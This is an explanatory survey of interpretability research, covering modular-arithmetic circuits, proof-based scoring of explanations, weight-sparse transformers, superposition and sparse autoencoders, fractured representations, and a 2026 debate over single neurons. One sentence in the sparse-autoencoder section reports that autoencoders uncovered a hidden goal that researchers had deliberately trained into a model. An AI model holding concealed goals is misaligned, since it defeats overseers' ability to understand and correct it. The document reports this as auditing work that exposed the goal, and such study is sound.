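Nanda and colleagues found traces of the algorithm throughout the weights. Of the 56 distinct frequencies, the weights that turn numbers into vectors had sizeable components at only six, and the rest of the network used five of those. The weights that turn neuron activations into scores lay almost entirely along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's norm.

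The neurons' combined activity along each of the ten directions followed the predicted sine or cosine of w(a+b), which explained 93% to 98% of the variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely matched a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency.

The ablations went further than the experiment on the video-game chip, where Jonas and Kording could only disable transistors. Nanda and colleagues replaced those 433 neurons with the formulas. The network's error, which was tiny to begin with, rose by 3%, and its accuracy did not change. When they removed the ten directions from the neurons' output, the error rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers. Keeping only the ten directions halved the original error, so the part of the output that the explanation left out had been making the network's error slightly higher.

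The researchers also used this explanation to study how the network learned its method. They measured how well the network did at different points in training with only the five frequencies, and how well it did without them. The rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while accuracy on unseen sums stayed low. That accuracy then jumped as the network lost its memorised answers. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method, each with its own set of three or four frequencies.

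A few lines of trigonometry describe what more than 200,000 weights compute. They predict the network's outputs and hold up when substituted directly for the parts they describe. This refutes the claim that learned weights never contain a readable algorithm. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Nanda and colleagues showed what the MLP computes but not how its ReLU neurons compute it. The paper explains this step as a form of numerical integration, in which many neurons together approximate an integral, and supports the explanation with a formal proof.

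A readable algorithm can also look disordered when it is analysed in the wrong coordinates. Researchers had searched networks that multiply modulo a prime for the same waves as in addition. They found a mixture of every frequency, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mixture to the analysis. Multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents if each number is written as a power of the same base. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, after which they repeat. So 6 × 5 is 3³ × 3⁵, the exponents add up to 8, which wraps round to 2, and 3² is 2 modulo 7. In a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113, sorting the numbers by exponent reduced the mixture to a few clean frequencies.

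### Clock and pizza

Networks trained on the same task can learn different algorithms. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on addition modulo 59. A standard transformer learned the rotation method, which they call the clock. When they fixed the attention at a constant value, so that the network could not use it to multiply, the network learned a different method.

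This second method, the pizza, also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two inputs. Pairs with the same total have midpoints on the same line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. For this it needs only absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons. The score becomes

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

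The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. In the example with modulus 7, the right answer to 5 + 4 gets a score of 0.90. For 6 + 3, which has the same answer, the inputs are nearly opposite each other and the score is 0.22. A clock would give the right answer a score of 1 in both cases.

The two explanations therefore predict different numbers, unlike many of the rival accounts of the XOR network, so Zhong and colleagues could check which was right. They restricted the second network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula about 75%. A single circle got only 32.8% of sums right, as expected from a method that fails on opposite numbers. With three circles, which are weak on different sums, accuracy reached 91.4%.

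The researchers mixed constant and ordinary attention in different proportions and found a fairly sharp switch from the pizza method to the clock method. The switch point depended on the network's width, and some networks seemed to combine the two methods.

Many of the networks used neither algorithm. Of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly, only 34% passed a strict test for arranging numbers in circles. With two to four layers, only 6% to 12% passed. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left their algorithms unexplained. So even for an elementary task, an explanation of one network doesn't necessarily apply to another.

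Networks that appear to use different algorithms may share a more general one. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 12 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, neurons that share a frequency narrow the answer down to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and combining groups with different frequencies leaves one candidate. Whether two networks run "the same algorithm" therefore depends on how detailed a description one wants.

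### Scoring an explanation by a proof

Whether an explanation is good enough is still a matter of judgement, even when it accounts for, say, 95% of the variance. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) suggest the harder test of using the explanation to prove that the network works.

Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their average accuracy was 99.92%. The explanation is that the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. Given 5, 20, 30 and 31, it puts about 77% of its attention on 31 and nearly all the rest on 30, so the model outputs 31.

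A proof in this setting is a calculation on the weights, together with a mathematical argument that the result cannot exceed the network's true accuracy. Its two scores are the number of arithmetic operations it takes and the accuracy it guarantees. In a review of such criteria, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) says the method tests an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

| What the proof uses | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
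|---|---|---|
| Nothing: it runs all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division of labour between attending and copying | 34 million | 95.3% |
| The full explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The full explanation, without one refinement | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof is shorter because attention produces a weighted average. If the network answers correctly on certain simple inputs, with at most three different numbers in each, it must also answer correctly on inputs that mix them. The third proof doesn't check even those simple inputs one by one, because it uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The proof in the last row leaves out a refinement based on the knowledge that some quantities barely vary with one of their inputs. Leaving it out halves the guarantee without making the proof noticeably shorter, which is good evidence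 that understanding the network strengthens the guarantee.

The fall from 99.92% to 70.2% comes largely from details the explanation leaves out. In the matrix that determines attention, the component for a number's size is about 620 times as large as the next one, so the remainder looks like noise. But this matrix is the product of several others, each with a small remainder of its own. A proof that ignores the details of these remainders has to allow for the most damaging way they could combine. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the possible error came out orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the guarantee became worthless. Some proofs with cruder limits on the remainders guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

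Errors with random signs partly cancel when added, so their worst-case total is much larger than their typical one. If 10,000 errors each have size 1 and a random sign, their total is typically around 100 in size, but someone who knows nothing about the signs has to allow for 10,000.

An explanation can describe the algorithm correctly and still give only a weak guarantee. These networks pick the largest number almost every time, but the explanation doesn't show why the leftover noise is harmless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason. Lillicrap and Kording's worry about description length may therefore apply to the noise in a network even where its main algorithm is simple. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for guarantees about typical behaviour instead of the worst case, which would be easier to obtain but less useful against an attacker.

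### Training for readable circuits

Arithmetic is a favourable case because a short rule for it exists whether or not a network finds it, while computer code is messier. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*) trained models to predict Python code, constrained to use very few connections.

After each training step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. It keeps fewer weights as training goes on, and in the sparsest models only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, which discourages the spreading of one concept across many parts of the network.

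Sparsity also removes misleading connections. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series on interpretability, describes "interference weights", which do nothing useful but can strongly link two parts that are never active together on real data. Someone reading the weights would naturally mistake such a link for a mechanism. Gao explains in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that the great advantage of sparse weights is being certain that no such links remain.

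Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a line of code. For each task, they used a program to search for the smallest set of parts of the network that could still do the task with every other part frozen at its average activation.

One of the tasks is to close a piece of quoted text. Python accepts single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark must match the opening one. The circuit has 12 parts and nine connections, and works in two steps:

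1. In the first MLP, one neuron is active on either kind of opening mark. Another is positive on a double mark and negative on a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text. A positive value raises the score for a double mark, and a negative value raises the score for a single one.

The circuit does the task almost perfectly by itself. Deleting only the circuits severely damaged performance across the tasks. On average the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

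The circuit for closing brackets provided a better test of understanding, because it exposed a flaw. The model must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, then checks whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give 0.05, less than the 0.1 from one bracket among 10. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they too use some kind of average.

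The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. They doubt that anyone could have traced the bracket circuit without knowing the task, since its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

### Checking the sparse circuits

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the work with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but the search could produce circuits that misdescribed the model. For example, it found a circuit with about 30 parts that followed a man's name with "is" and a woman's with "when" with over 95% accuracy, though this pattern makes no sense in English. The circuit for the sensible version, with "he" and "she", needed about 10 parts.

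Another of Drori's tests used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun should match the first person. In the sentences used to find the circuits, the two people always had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun of the opposite gender to the second person. On new sentences where both people had the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it almost none, so they were using a different rule from the model.

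Drori attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse training. Replacing the unused parts with zeros, rather than with averages as Gao and colleagues did, may also contribute to it. Drori found that zeros gave smaller circuits but later regretted using them.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined single weights instead of searching for circuits. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. The rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. Rules that covered more than half the text did not count.

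| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model of Python | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model of stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages exclude weights that are exactly zero. The drop between the columns reflects plausible rules that fitted the text they came from but failed on new text. Sparse training greatly improves the results on new text, but even in the best model about 85% of the nonzero weights have no short description that passes. Some of these weights may make sense only as part of a group, and many have almost no effect.

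### The price of readability

Critics of this approach argue that gentle pressure towards readability will leave a network about as messy as before, while strong pressure will prevent it from finding the solutions that make deep learning work. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports both outcomes in a vision transformer that had some of its weights removed after training. With 70% of the weights gone, the circuits for recognising particular classes of image grew slightly, from 19.8% of the network's parts to about 21%. With 90% gone, the model had almost no accuracy left.

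Training a network to be sparse from the start avoids the first half of the dilemma, as the 16-fold reduction in circuit size shows. The second half is a serious problem, because Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. They see room for improvement, partly because many of the neurons in their models do nothing, but they don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

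The researchers would still like to build a readable model as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use it as a guide to what to look for in larger ones. Such a model would be worth building if ordinary models use similar mechanisms. To test whether they do, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

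Making the sparse models wider without adding non-zero weights made them both more capable and easier to read. But Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies sparse training to the harder task of predicting steps in computer-checked mathematical proofs. Its models have about 416 million weights, of which up to 90% are zero. They have the same depth and width as most of OpenAI's, so they test the method on new material but not at a larger scale. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that no simple description can capture. Modular addition and matching quotation marks are too simple to show whether this is true.

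## Whether concepts are mixed together inside the network

An engineer has to choose a unit before measuring anything. In the invented trace of a slow request, a timer that covered half of storage and a third of spelling would have been as accurate as one for storage alone, but nobody could have learned much from it. Readings from single neurons may similarly mix parts of different concepts in a network without specially sparse connections.

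Researchers still had a good reason to start with neurons. The residual stream has no natural axes. If someone rotated every vector in it, and rotated the weights that read from it and write to it to match, the numbers in the stream would change but the network's outputs would not. Neurons do have natural axes because the function f acts on each one separately, so a rotation just before that step would change the result. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, explain that this encourages features to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

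Many neurons in vision networks respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle, but others respond to unrelated things, like poetry and dice. In language models, neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare. When GPT-4 wrote short descriptions of about 307,000 neurons in a version of GPT-2, only 5,203 of the descriptions accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. Most researchers concluded that the neuron was the wrong unit to study, though some of them reconsidered this in 2026.

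### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They built a model in which the right answer is known because the experimenters supply the features. Its input x is a list of n feature values, most of them zero at any moment. A matrix W squeezes the list into a vector h = Wx with only m dimensions, and the same matrix, transposed, tries to recover the list:

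x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W gives the direction in which the model stores one feature. The entry of WᵀW for two features is the dot product of their columns, which measures how much one feature shows up in the reading of the other. Training adjusts W and b to make x′ as close to x as possible.

When all five features are always active, a model with two dimensions gives two of them perpendicular directions and ignores the other three. But when the five features are equally important and each is active 5% of the time, the best solution is to represent all five, with their directions 72° apart in a regular pentagon.

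Call the features A to E, in order around the pentagon. If the arrows have length 1 and only A is active, with a value of 1, the reading for each feature is the cosine of its angle from A. That angle is 72° for B and E, and 144° for C and D.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading before ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU | 1 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 |
| After ReLU, with longer arrows and b = −0.45 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

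ReLU removes the negative interference without adding any error. The negative bias b then removes the positive interference, and making the arrows about 1.2 times as long makes up for what the bias subtracts from A. Without ReLU, the interference in the other four readings would add up to a squared error of 1.5, more than the squared error of 1 from ignoring A altogether. Elhage and colleagues note that a purely linear model never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

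The arrangement fails when certain features are active together. For example, when A and C are both active, their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along B, so the model outputs 0.45 for B and zero for both A and C. This rarely matters if the features are rare. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, none is active 77% of the time, exactly one is active 20% of the time, and two or more are active about 2% of the time. At that rate, if features are either on or off, the pentagon's average squared error is about 0.03, compared with 0.14 for storing two features and making the best constant guess for the rest. If each feature is on half the time, the pentagon's error rises to 1.5, while the other strategy's rises only to 0.75.

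In the actual experiments, an active feature can have any value between 0 and 1, and a large bias would distort weakly active features. With the numbers in the table, a feature at half strength would come out at 0.28 instead of 0.5. The trained models therefore have only a slight negative bias, which leaves some interference.

A real network has far more than two dimensions. Two directions chosen at random in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in absolute value, so each pair of features would interfere very little, though many small interferences can add up. The toy models also tend to represent features that occur together with perpendicular directions, and features that never occur together with overlapping ones. If large networks do the same, it would help explain why one neuron can respond to things as unrelated as poetry and dice.

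Elhage and colleagues gave their toy model a hidden layer of ReLU neurons. When they made the features rarer, the model shifted from neurons with one meaning to neurons with several, though a single model could contain both kinds. Another version calculated absolute values with its features in superposition, so networks can compute with such features as well as store them. The researchers say it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. The toy model proves that superposition can happen, but the experimenters chose its features from a list they wrote themselves, and nobody has such a list for a language model.

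### Neurons with several meanings for other reasons

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. A network could have two features and two neurons and still spread each feature over both neurons. Each neuron would then seem to have two meanings, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A rotation would separate the features completely. No rotation can do this in superposition, because there are more features than axes.

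A calculation can also require mixed neurons. One way for a network to multiply x by y is to use the identity

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

and approximate each square with several ReLU neurons. For 3 × 5, this gives 64/4 − 4/4 = 15. Someone who varied x and y separately would find neurons that respond to either one and might call them polysemantic, but each has one clear job, which is to respond to the sum or the difference.

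A neuron can also appear to mix concepts when it tracks a single concept the investigator doesn't know. For example, someone who has never learned thermodynamics might study a neuron that tracks the entropy of a physical system. Its activation would rise when the system warms up, and also when two gases mix at a constant temperature. These would look like two unrelated meanings until the investigator learned what entropy is.

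### Unmixing the features

If features overlap but only a few are active at once, it may be possible to work out which ones produced a given activation vector. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to do this without knowing the features in advance. It works on vectors h that researchers have recorded from one place in a finished network:

1. The encoder compares h with every item on a long list and computes a strength for each, z = ReLU(Eh + c). The matrix E and the vector c are learned.
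2. A sparsity rule limits how many strengths can be above zero. One kind of SAE keeps only the k largest, and another adds a penalty for the total strength.
3. The decoder rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum, ĥ = d₀ + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where each item has its own learned direction d.
4. The loss is the squared distance between h and ĥ, plus the penalty if there is one. Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to reduce it over a very large number of recorded vectors.
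5. A person or a language model looks at passages where an item is strongly active and writes a label for it.

On the pentagon, an SAE with five items would ideally learn the five arrows, so that z recovers the original x. It still couldn't distinguish A and C active together from a weaker B alone, because both produce the same h.

In a typical case, *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a list of 16,384 items for the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2 small, with a target of 32 active items at a time. Each vector of 768 hard-to-read numbers becomes a sum of about 32 items, each of which can be labeled.

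Labelling is the only step that involves human concepts. The loss does not reward an item for having a meaning, so it was encouraging that many items had one. In an early demonstration, researchers at Anthropic applied SAEs to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and studied a list of 4,096 items in detail. They argued that a typical item was interpretable, and that several had specific effects on the network's output and matched no single neuron.

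SAEs have since revealed things in larger models that nobody had specifically looked for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team credits SAEs with showing that models represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. The team also mentions that SAEs were used to extract a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. These discoveries are real, but they could have been made even if the SAEs' lists of features were incomplete and other features on them were wrong.

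### What the reconstruction leaves out

One way to measure what is missing is to put ĥ in place of h, run the rest of the network and see how much worse it predicts the next token. A popular scale called "loss recovered" makes the results look good, mainly because it compares them with replacing all the activations with zeros, which is very destructive. Suppose a model has a loss of 2, which rises to 3 with the SAE's reconstruction and to 13 with zeros. The SAE has then recovered 10 of the 11 points, or 91%, even though the typical probability of the correct token has fallen from 13.5% to 5%.

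In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of research notes, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq proposes a more informative measure, which uses scaling laws to estimate how much training computation would produce a model that performs as poorly as the one with the SAE in it. The best result Bushnaq knew of was about a tenth of the original model's training computation, from an SAE with 16 million items that OpenAI trained on GPT-4. Bushnaq guessed that most others scored between a hundredth and a tenth. These figures are for one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation from layer to layer would need several.

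Others in the discussion agreed that the usual scores make SAEs look better than they are, but said that it is hard to find the right scaling curve for a given model, and that a method can be useful despite a large loss. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because, as Bushnaq notes, keeping the original neurons reconstructs the activations perfectly but leaves the problem SAEs were meant to solve.

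### Whether there is one right list

A researcher must choose the length of an SAE's list of features, and the length affects which features appear. A short list might have one feature for famous scientists where a longer one has separate features for Einstein and Curie. This would be harmless if longer lists only added detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested the stronger hope that SAEs find a unique and complete list of features that cannot be broken down further.

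"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" reports that adding some features from larger SAEs to smaller ones improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had been incomplete. Larger SAEs also contain features that combine several concepts. A second SAE, trained on the directions that a first one had learned, often broke them down into simpler parts. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

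Bushnaq gives a reason to think that no single list could be right. Suppose a model stores 1,000 animals in a space of 50 dimensions, and each dimension stands for an attribute such as size or furriness. One part of the model looks up facts about elephants, so it reads the elephant direction. Another part reads only furriness, to judge whether an animal could trigger someone's allergy. If the list contains animals, the elephant part has one connection and the allergy part has up to 1,000. If it contains attributes, the allergy part has one connection and the elephant part has 50. A list with both doesn't help, because the animals alone already add up to the whole activation vector, and so do the attributes, so counting both in full would give twice the vector.

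A commenter replied that the attributes are the true units in this example, since the model cannot represent an elephant apart from the attributes elephants have. Bushnaq answered that one may call them that, but a description in terms of attributes would still hide the part that detects elephants. The suggested remedy is to look for the separate computations first and infer the features from what each one reads and writes. The right unit then depends on the question, as it does in other engineering.

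### Simple probes as rivals

Researchers can test whether SAEs are useful without settling which features are real. In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (March 2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used SAEs to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and tested the detectors on kinds of requests absent from their training data. They compared them with a linear probe, which multiplies each entry of the activation vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. An SAE's items are computed from the same activations, so they contain no extra information. The team hoped that a detector built from a few meaningful items would rely on fewer accidental patterns in the training data, and so work better on unfamiliar requests.

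The linear probes did better and take much less compute. Similar work elsewhere also contributed to the team's decision to give SAEs a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, for example, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions that should favour SAEs. SAEs at first seemed promising for spotting misleading correlations and poor-quality datasets, but simple baselines achieved similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of that research, adds that newer SAEs reconstruct activations better without a matching gain on tasks people care about.

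These experiments are strong evidence against using SAEs, at least those available in 2025, to detect something already known, but weaker evidence against the idea that features overlap. A probe needs labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a concept they haven't thought of. DeepMind's team still calls SAEs a powerful tool for discovery, but recommends building a dataset when looking for something specific. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later move away from complete reverse engineering in general.

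SAEs remain in use in 2026, and much of the new research concerns their weaknesses. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines why both SAEs and linear probes fail when familiar properties appear in new combinations. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that an SAE can perform well without its features being reproducible. Other researchers are changing the training objective. The method in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* is meant to preserve what a simple classifier could read from the activations, but it doesn't guarantee that the original network could use the reconstruction, or that each labelled concept ends up in only a few features.

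### Fractured concepts

Superposition is a fairly hopeful diagnosis because it implies that the network has clean features that are hard to separate. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) suspect that ordinary training often doesn't produce such features. They call a representation fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should be independent affect each other. If a network has one mechanism for adding pencils and another for adding geese, no method, however good, will find a single feature for "addition".

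Their evidence comes from networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. Running the network on every pixel produces the picture, and recording one neuron on every pixel produces a picture of everything that neuron does. Researchers can therefore inspect the whole network by eye.

Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary program made small random changes to the networks that drew them to produce the next generation. Visitors chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then trained the same layers from random weights to draw the same skull, using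 gradient descent, the usual method.

The two skulls look the same, but the neurons that produce them show different patterns. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and continues through the later ones, and different neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's neurons show an irregular patchwork, with no symmetry until the final output. When Kumar and colleagues changed one weight at a time, some changes to the bred network opened the mouth or made an eye wink, while every change they made to the trained network distorted the skull in a meaningless way.

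The trained network might still have tidy features in a rotated form, lying along combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues tried another set of axes, chosen to capture the most variation, and still found disorder. Such axes could not reveal features in superposition, since there are never more axes than neurons. They also changed all the weights at once in random directions, which is a better test because it doesn't depend on any choice of axes. Only the bred skull kept changing in meaningful ways. This shows that the two networks are organised differently, but the test measures how they respond to damage, not whether a person could explain them.

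### From one skull to a language model

The comparison differs from a language model's training in several ways. The network was trained on a single skull, so learning that skulls in general are symmetrical would not have helped it. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might represent symmetry once and reuse it. They tested only simple networks without attention, and acknowledge that other architectures may behave differently.

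The bred network had advantages too. Its ancestors started small and grew, and symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull. The people choosing the pictures probably liked symmetry. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced these people with AI models that look at pictures. The resulting skull network was much less fractured than the trained one, but its weights did not neatly control features like a mouth or an eye.

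*Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (Do, Shah and colleagues, 2026) examines wiring, because Picbreeder's networks have unusually few connections. When the researchers kept a bred network's wiring and retrained the other weights, gradient descent produced partly symmetrical neurons. They also had some success without that wiring by repeatedly removing neurons that duplicated others, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard ways of removing the same number of weights did not work, and the depth of the network had to suit the picture. Gradient descent can therefore find more orderly solutions, but in these experiments it depended heavily on the network's wiring and depth.

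*Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, which trains a second network to compress the first one's activations and penalises the first for activations that the second cannot rebuild. Unlike an SAE, which describes a network after training, this method changes what the network learns. With it, gradient descent drew a butterfly using much more regular neurons, though not from every random starting point, and with a slightly worse fit to the butterfly's body. Kenneth Stanley, one of the researchers, also worked on Picbreeder and the skull study.

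The method also affected how fast a network learned a general rule. A small transformer learning division modulo 97 typically needed 98,000 training steps before it could solve problems it had not seen, but only 8,000 with the best version of the method. In some versions, even a second network that never learned anything sped up learning, so part of the benefit may come from forcing activations through any narrow channel. Ordinary training also learned the rule eventually, as it did in the network that adds by rotation, so fracture is not inevitable.

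For language models the evidence is mostly indirect. When Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, it answered 9 every time, but for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese it answered 10 every time. GPT-4 gets both right. Addition may have become a single mechanism, or more training data may have improved several separate ones. As in the skull example, we can't tell which from correct answers alone. This also means that good performance can never count against the hypothesis.

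Sheppard and colleagues report evidence on both sides. Researchers have found smooth, regular structures in language models for counting, colours and the days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that did not alter its meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that models may represent well-covered subjects in a unified way and poorly covered ones in fragments. They also warn against assuming that an unreadable representation is a bad one, since it could be orderly in a way that people don't yet recognise.

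Interventions could test this one concept at a time. If a model uses the same mechanism to add pencils and geese, changing an internal value so that the pencil total comes out one too high should also make the goose total one too high. If only the pencil total changes, the researcher has found a mechanism for adding pencils and still needs to look for the one that adds geese.

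## The 2026 dispute over reading individual neurons

By 2026, most interpretability researchers had stopped using single neurons as their unit of study, because so many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. In October of that year, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own best examples. He presents this as a working hypothesis. Cammarata works at the interpretability startup Goodfire. While at OpenAI, he collected some of those examples with Olah and later started the 2023 project that used GPT-4 to describe GPT-2's neurons.

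### Cats, cars and a V shape

The best-known polysemantic neuron, in the early image-recognition network InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. If so, it resembles the imagined neuron that tracks entropy, which seems to have two meanings until the investigator learns the right concept.

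Almost any two kinds of picture have some shape in common, so explaining a neuron by a shared shape requires a prediction that could fail. A V-shape detector should respond to V shapes that belong to neither cats nor cars, and should respond less to a cat's face with the V edited out.

Cammarata also withdraws an example that he and Olah found in 2019. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They took this to mean that the network was storing the car in a combination of dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neurons recover it, and superposition of this kind is useful only if they do. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published one.

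Cammarata's retrained networks are stronger evidence. Almost none of the neurons in the original InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the network with newer architectural improvements that other researchers had designed to help deep layers learn. With the same model size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret. Since the new network is no larger, the original's limited size cannot be the whole reason its neurons were hard to interpret.

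He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If networks use superposition when they have too few neurons, individual neurons in the small ones should have combined unrelated things. Instead, they responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is a good test because the two explanations predict different results, but it depends on someone's judgement of what is easy to interpret, and an image classifier has far fewer things to distinguish than a language model.

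### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires new meanings next to those it already has. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy". Later in training it also detected "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An illustration in the essay shows a similar chain from the Japanese character 崎 to "-saki", "Miyazaki" and "Nausicaä", the heroine of a Miyazaki film.

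Someone who saw only the two ends of such a chain would call the neuron polysemantic. But each step follows from the one before, and an investigator who has the training history can reconstruct the chain. In superposition, the pairing of meanings is arbitrary, so knowing one gives no clue to the other.

This changes the investigator's task more than it changes the neuron. If a neuron is active on both "iy" and "do it yourself", its activity alone still doesn't show which one is present, and later parts of the network must still use context to tell them apart. Whether responding to both counts as one job or two depends on whether a shared history is enough to make them one.

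### Why 90% and 1.7% are not comparable

Every neuron has a positive and a negative pole, one for each sign of its activation. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also have related minor uses. About 7% do two related things, and he cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%. He contrasts these results with the 1.7% of neurons that OpenAI's 2023 project could interpret by its most generous measure. That figure matches the share of neurons whose descriptions explained more than half of the variation in their activation.

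The projects studied different models and counted different units, so these numbers don't mean that neurons became 50 times more readable. A neuron with one function when positive and an unrelated function when negative would count as a failure for a single description, but as two successes in a count of poles. Language models in 2023 were also much worse at writing descriptions, so a neuron could fail because GPT-4 had described it badly.

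Most importantly, the projects set different standards. Suppose a neuron is active at a constant strength on 1% of words, all of them about boats. The description "words about boats" covers those words and another 1% of words on which the neuron is inactive. It therefore accounts for only 49% of the variation in the neuron's activity and narrowly misses the 2023 standard. But an auditor who asked whether the neuron has one main job would say yes.

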